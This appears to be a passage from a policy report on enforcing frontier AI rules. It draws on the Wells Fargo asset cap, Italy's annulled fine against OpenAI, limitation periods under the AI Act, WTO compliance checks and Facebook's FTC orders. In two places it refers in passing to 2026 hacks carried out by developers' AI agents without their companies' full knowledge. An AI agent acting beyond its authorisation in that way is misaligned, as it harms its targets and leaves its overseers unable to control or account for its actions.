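Regulators can also stop a company from growing until it fixes its faults, while leaving its existing business alone. The best-known example is the Federal Reserve's order of 2 February 2018 against Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks. The bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and other abuses had come to light since. The bank had paid $185 million over the accounts in 2016, but fines had not been enough to change it.

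The order barred Wells Fargo from letting its assets, averaged over two quarters, exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank had 60 days to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management. It then had to carry out the plans and pay for an independent review. The cap would stay until the Federal Reserve was satisfied.

Wells Fargo expected to meet the conditions within about a year. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after seven years and four months. By the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets had grown from about $2.5 trillion to about $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's were still close to their level when the cap began.

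The cap clearly put pressure on the bank, which replaced its chief executive and rebuilt its risk controls. The bank had a strong reason to finish the work because it lost more business each year the cap stayed in place, and the regulator didn't have to estimate the right fine in advance. It's harder to show that the cap protected customers quickly. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts, some of it for conduct that had continued after 2018. The cap also had side effects, and in April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

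An AI regulator would first have to decide what to cap. Training computation is the nearest equivalent to a bank's total assets. A regulator could bar a developer from training a model with more computation than its largest existing one until an outsider had checked its test environments. But the developer could still make a more capable model through better training methods or data. A cap on new releases would be harder to get around, though it would not address risks from models the developer uses internally.

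The pressure would also be greater than on Wells Fargo, which remained profitable at a fixed size for seven years. A frontier developer that could not release a new model for one year might lose most of its customers to competitors. A regulator would therefore need to set narrower conditions for lifting the cap and check them within weeks. It would also have to let the developer ship security fixes to its existing models, or the order could leave users less safe.

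## Appeals, follow-up and repeated breaches

A company can challenge a finding in court, and the court may overturn it. No court has yet reviewed a finding made under a frontier AI law. The closest precedent is a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### What a court can do with a finding

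If the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, the developer has two months to challenge the fine in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. EU judges can normally uphold or annul a decision, but not rewrite it. For fines, Article 101 also lets them reduce or increase the amount. Increases are rare, though in 2007 the court very slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF.

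The company still owes the fine while the case continues, although the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment. Cases can last years. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android system in July 2018, and the General Court cut the fine to about €4.1 billion in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld that amount only in mid-2026, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* (2026).

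The table shows the usual grounds of challenge and how each might come up in an AI Act case.

| Ground | The company's argument | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The regulator had no power to decide the case | The models were still in research, which the Act exempts |
| Procedure | The regulator did not give the company a fair chance to answer | The fine covers a failure that the preliminary findings left out |
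| Evidence | The facts do not prove the breach | The file does not show which model carried out a hack |
| Reasoning | The decision skips a necessary step | The Commission does not explain why the company was negligent |
| Proportionality | The sanction is too heavy for the breach | The Commission withdraws a model when a small repair would do |

EU judges usually check a regulator's complex technical assessments only for clear errors, so a developer may do better to challenge the Commission's procedure than its assessment of a model's risks. In 2022, the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper notes of its meetings with other companies. The AI Office talks informally with many developers, so it would be wise to record anything one of them tells it about a rival.

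A fine could also be overturned on appeal if the regulator has not assessed fault. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken data protection law but annulled its €746 million fine because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The AI Act also requires intent or negligence for a fine, so the Commission's fines could be annulled for the same reason.

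A regulator can sometimes impose a new fine when a court annuls the first. After the General Court annulled Intel's €1.06 billion competition fine in 2022, the Commission fined the company €376 million for the part of the breach that the court had not overturned.

American appeals courts can also reduce a penalty. A California court cut about $42 million from the penalties against Johnson & Johnson because the state had no evidence of what sales staff had said to doctors in conversation. It upheld the remaining $302 million.

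Companies can challenge a designation as well as a fine. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report in *European Legal Update* that in June 2026 the General Court annulled a decision designating Meta under the Digital Markets Act.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It suspended the order in April, subject to nine conditions.

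The Garante announced its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), that December. It concluded that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it started
- told people too little about how it used their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT
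- launched without a system for checking users' ages
- failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

The fine came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. The Garante treated the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks as connected and fined OpenAI €9 million for them together. It fined OpenAI only €320,000 for not reporting the data breach that had started the case. The breach had affected at most 440 Italian users, and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly.

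The Garante fined OpenAI €5.68 million for failing to run the campaign properly, almost 18 times the fine for the unreported breach. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, and its chief technology officer gave an interview to one of them. But the order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante beforehand, and it had not done so. The Garante also doubted that the campaign would reach the people whose data OpenAI had probably collected.

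OpenAI also argued that it was a small research organisation that had not expected to run a mass consumer service, and that the Garante could not presume negligence. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes personal data, not after its product succeeds. It found OpenAI seriously negligent, partly because the company had said it increased its compliance work as ChatGPT grew. The Commission could make the same argument against a developer that says it improved its safeguards only after a hack.

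The Garante gave OpenAI some credit for later improvements, such as clearer privacy notices. It also ordered a new six-month media campaign. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI raised ten objections. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first objection, on jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine.

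Under EU data protection law, a company that handles data across borders answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. Italy's authority, the Garante, had formally opened its case 20 days earlier but did not decide it until November 2024.

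The Garante kept the breaches it considered finished before February 2024 and sent the continuing ones, including a complaint about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, to Ireland. The judge held that it should have sent everything. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national authorities, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision.

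The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought the Garante took the questions in the wrong order, because a court would have to study the merits of each breach to find out which authority had the power to judge it.

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge removed one authority without showing that another could replace it. Their best example is the unreported data breach. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's deadline for reporting it expired before the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary, so it is hard to see how Ireland would have jurisdiction over the breach. Christakis and Monga warn that a foreign company could escape pending fines by establishing itself in the EU. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese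 developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, and all their cases could fail if it set one up in time.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take over the case (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The 2019 opinion supports this view, since under it proceedings continue before the new lead authority. But the opinion is guidance, and the Rome judge did not rule on Ireland's powers. An Irish fine for what happened in March 2023 would probably lead to another appeal about jurisdiction.

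There is little evidence that OpenAI chose the February date to defeat the formal case. Its new privacy notice, dated 15 December 2023, was already due to take effect on 15 February 2024, although the Garante had been investigating since March 2023. Another company could still time such a move to defeat a case.

The same tactic would not work under the AI Act, because only the Commission can fine model providers, wherever in the EU they set up.

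### What remains open in Italy

The judgment did not clear OpenAI, and no court has ruled on whether the company had a legal basis for training its models. Garante Privacy has taken the decision off its website and says the removal is temporary.

In June, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal. The Court of Cassation has already overturned the Rome court in another case involving the Garante, so an appeal could succeed. In 2024 the Rome court annulled a €26.5 million fine on the energy company Enel Energia after finding that the Garante had missed a deadline. The Court of Cassation ruled that the deadline ran only from the formal accusation, according to Mondaq's *Enel vs. Garante Case*. Appeals can be slow, however. For example, a July 2026 judgment of the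 Corte di Cassazione (2026) concerned a Milan ruling from December 2023.

Ireland's data protection authority has named OpenAI among the companies whose AI products it supervised between 2021 and 2025, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). That supervision is usually voluntary. It does not certify that a product is lawful or replace a ruling on the Italian allegations.

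The Garante can still punish AI companies that have no EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, 2026). The company has no office in the EU, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* (2026).

### Time limits under the AI Act

The European Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to fine a model provider. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total. Article 10 of the Commission's implementing regulation also suspends the period while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

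Suppose a developer fails to assess a model's risks until 1 September 2026. The table leaves out the small delay caused by the rule that periods start on the next working day.

| Date | Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The breach ends | 1 September 2031 |
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission requests information | 1 March 2032 |
| 1 June 2028 | It sends preliminary findings, its last investigative step | 1 June 2033 |
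| 1 June 2029 | It fines the developer | In time |
| 1 August 2029 | The developer sues, and the clock stops | 3 years and 10 months left |
| 1 August 2033 | The court annuls the fine because of a procedural error | 1 June 2037 |

The Commission would then have until June 2037 to correct the error and impose a new fine. Further investigative steps could extend the deadline, but only to 1 September 2040, which is the ten-year limit plus the four years in court.

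Article 11 gives the Commission another five years to collect a fine. This period starts when the decision becomes final, so a company cannot use it up by appealing. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts the period, and it pauses while the company has extra time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement. If the court in the example upheld the fine and nobody appealed, the Commission would have until about autumn 2038 to collect it.

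### Reopening a closed case

The Commission can reopen a case that it closed without a fine. Article 6 gives four examples of when it might do so:

- The measures it requested to reduce a systemic risk turn out to be ineffective.
- The provider breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding.
- The Commission closed the case on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The systemic risks of the model change significantly.

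The third example is relevant to the July 2026 hacks because the companies did not always know what their agents had done. After closing its inquiry, the Commission could reopen the case if a later search of the test records revealed more incidents, even if the original answers had been honest. The fourth example could apply if a developer gave an existing model new tools or retrained it to work for longer without supervision.

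The five-year limitation period keeps running after the Commission closes a case. If the Commission accepted commitments in June 2027 and took no further steps, its power to fine the developer for the original breach would expire around June 2032. A developer that broke its commitments in 2033 could face a case about its new conduct, but probably not about the old breach. The Commission could avoid this by checking on the commitments regularly, since an investigative step would restart the limitation period.

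### How the World Trade Organization checks compliance

A regulator also has to check whether a company has fixed the problem. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a separate procedure for checking compliance after one government wins a case against another.

The losing country first gets a "reasonable period" to change its rules, normally no more than 15 months. If the two sides disagree about whether the change is good enough, a second panel decides, with the same members as the first where possible. If the losing country still has not complied, the winning country can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the trade harm the breach is causing. The winning country normally gets no compensation for earlier losses.

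A dispute about American meat labels went through all of these steps. The United States required shops to state which country beef and pork came from. Meat companies therefore had to keep foreign animals apart from American ones, and many found it cheaper to buy only American animals. Canada and Mexico complained, and in July 2012 the WTO ruled that the system discriminated against their livestock.

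The United States had until 23 May 2013 to comply. On that day it introduced a new rule requiring labels to state where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A second WTO panel found in 2014 that this rule treated imported animals even worse than the old one, because it required more sorting and record-keeping. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the main finding in May 2015.

Canada then asked permission to retaliate by about C$3.1 billion a year. In December 2015 the arbitrators allowed C$1.055 billion a year for Canada and US$228 million for Mexico. They counted lost exports but refused to count the lower prices that farmers received at home. Congress repealed the beef and pork labels 11 days later, seven years after Canada first complained and before either country had retaliated.

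An AI regulator could face the same problem if a developer's fix is faulty. A developer ordered to monitor its tests might buy a system that produces so many more alerts that staff miss the important ones. Someone other than the developer needs to test whether the change works. Under the AI Act this would be the Commission, which could appoint outside experts but would otherwise be checking compliance with its own decision. The limit on retaliation would be a poor model for AI fines because it covers at most the ongoing harm and does little to deter a country from breaking the rules for a few years.

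The WTO's system has worked much less well since December 2019, when the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear new cases because the United States had blocked appointments. A country that loses can still appeal, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. Members have appealed more than 20 rulings since the body stopped hearing new cases. Some members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

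The EU has good reason to keep a fine in force during an appeal. A developer can still spend years in court, but it must pay the fine or provide a guarantee in the meantime.

### Breaking an earlier order

Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 shows how much a sanction can grow when a company breaks an order it has already accepted. The FTC's 2012 order carried no penalty. It settled claims that Facebook had told users they could keep information private, then let others see it. The order banned misleading statements about privacy and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

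In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order. For example, users could limit their posts to friends, but apps their friends installed could still collect the information. Civil penalties were then up to $42,530 per violation and tens of millions of users were affected, so the theoretical maximum was very large. Facebook agreed to pay about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

The new order was also much stricter. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. A false certification could expose him to personal penalties, whereas the first order had left responsibility mostly with the company as a whole.

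The FTC approved its settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. The dissenting commissioners objected that it protected the company's executives from liability for past conduct. Because Facebook settled, no court ruled on whether it had broken the 2012 order.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, now called Meta, had also violated the stricter order, and proposed to stop the company from profiting from data about children and teenagers. Meta denied the allegation and challenged the proceedings in court.

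If the state lawsuits against OpenAI end in consent orders, the wording of those orders will matter more than the initial settlement payment, because any later penalty will require the states to prove that the company broke a specific term.
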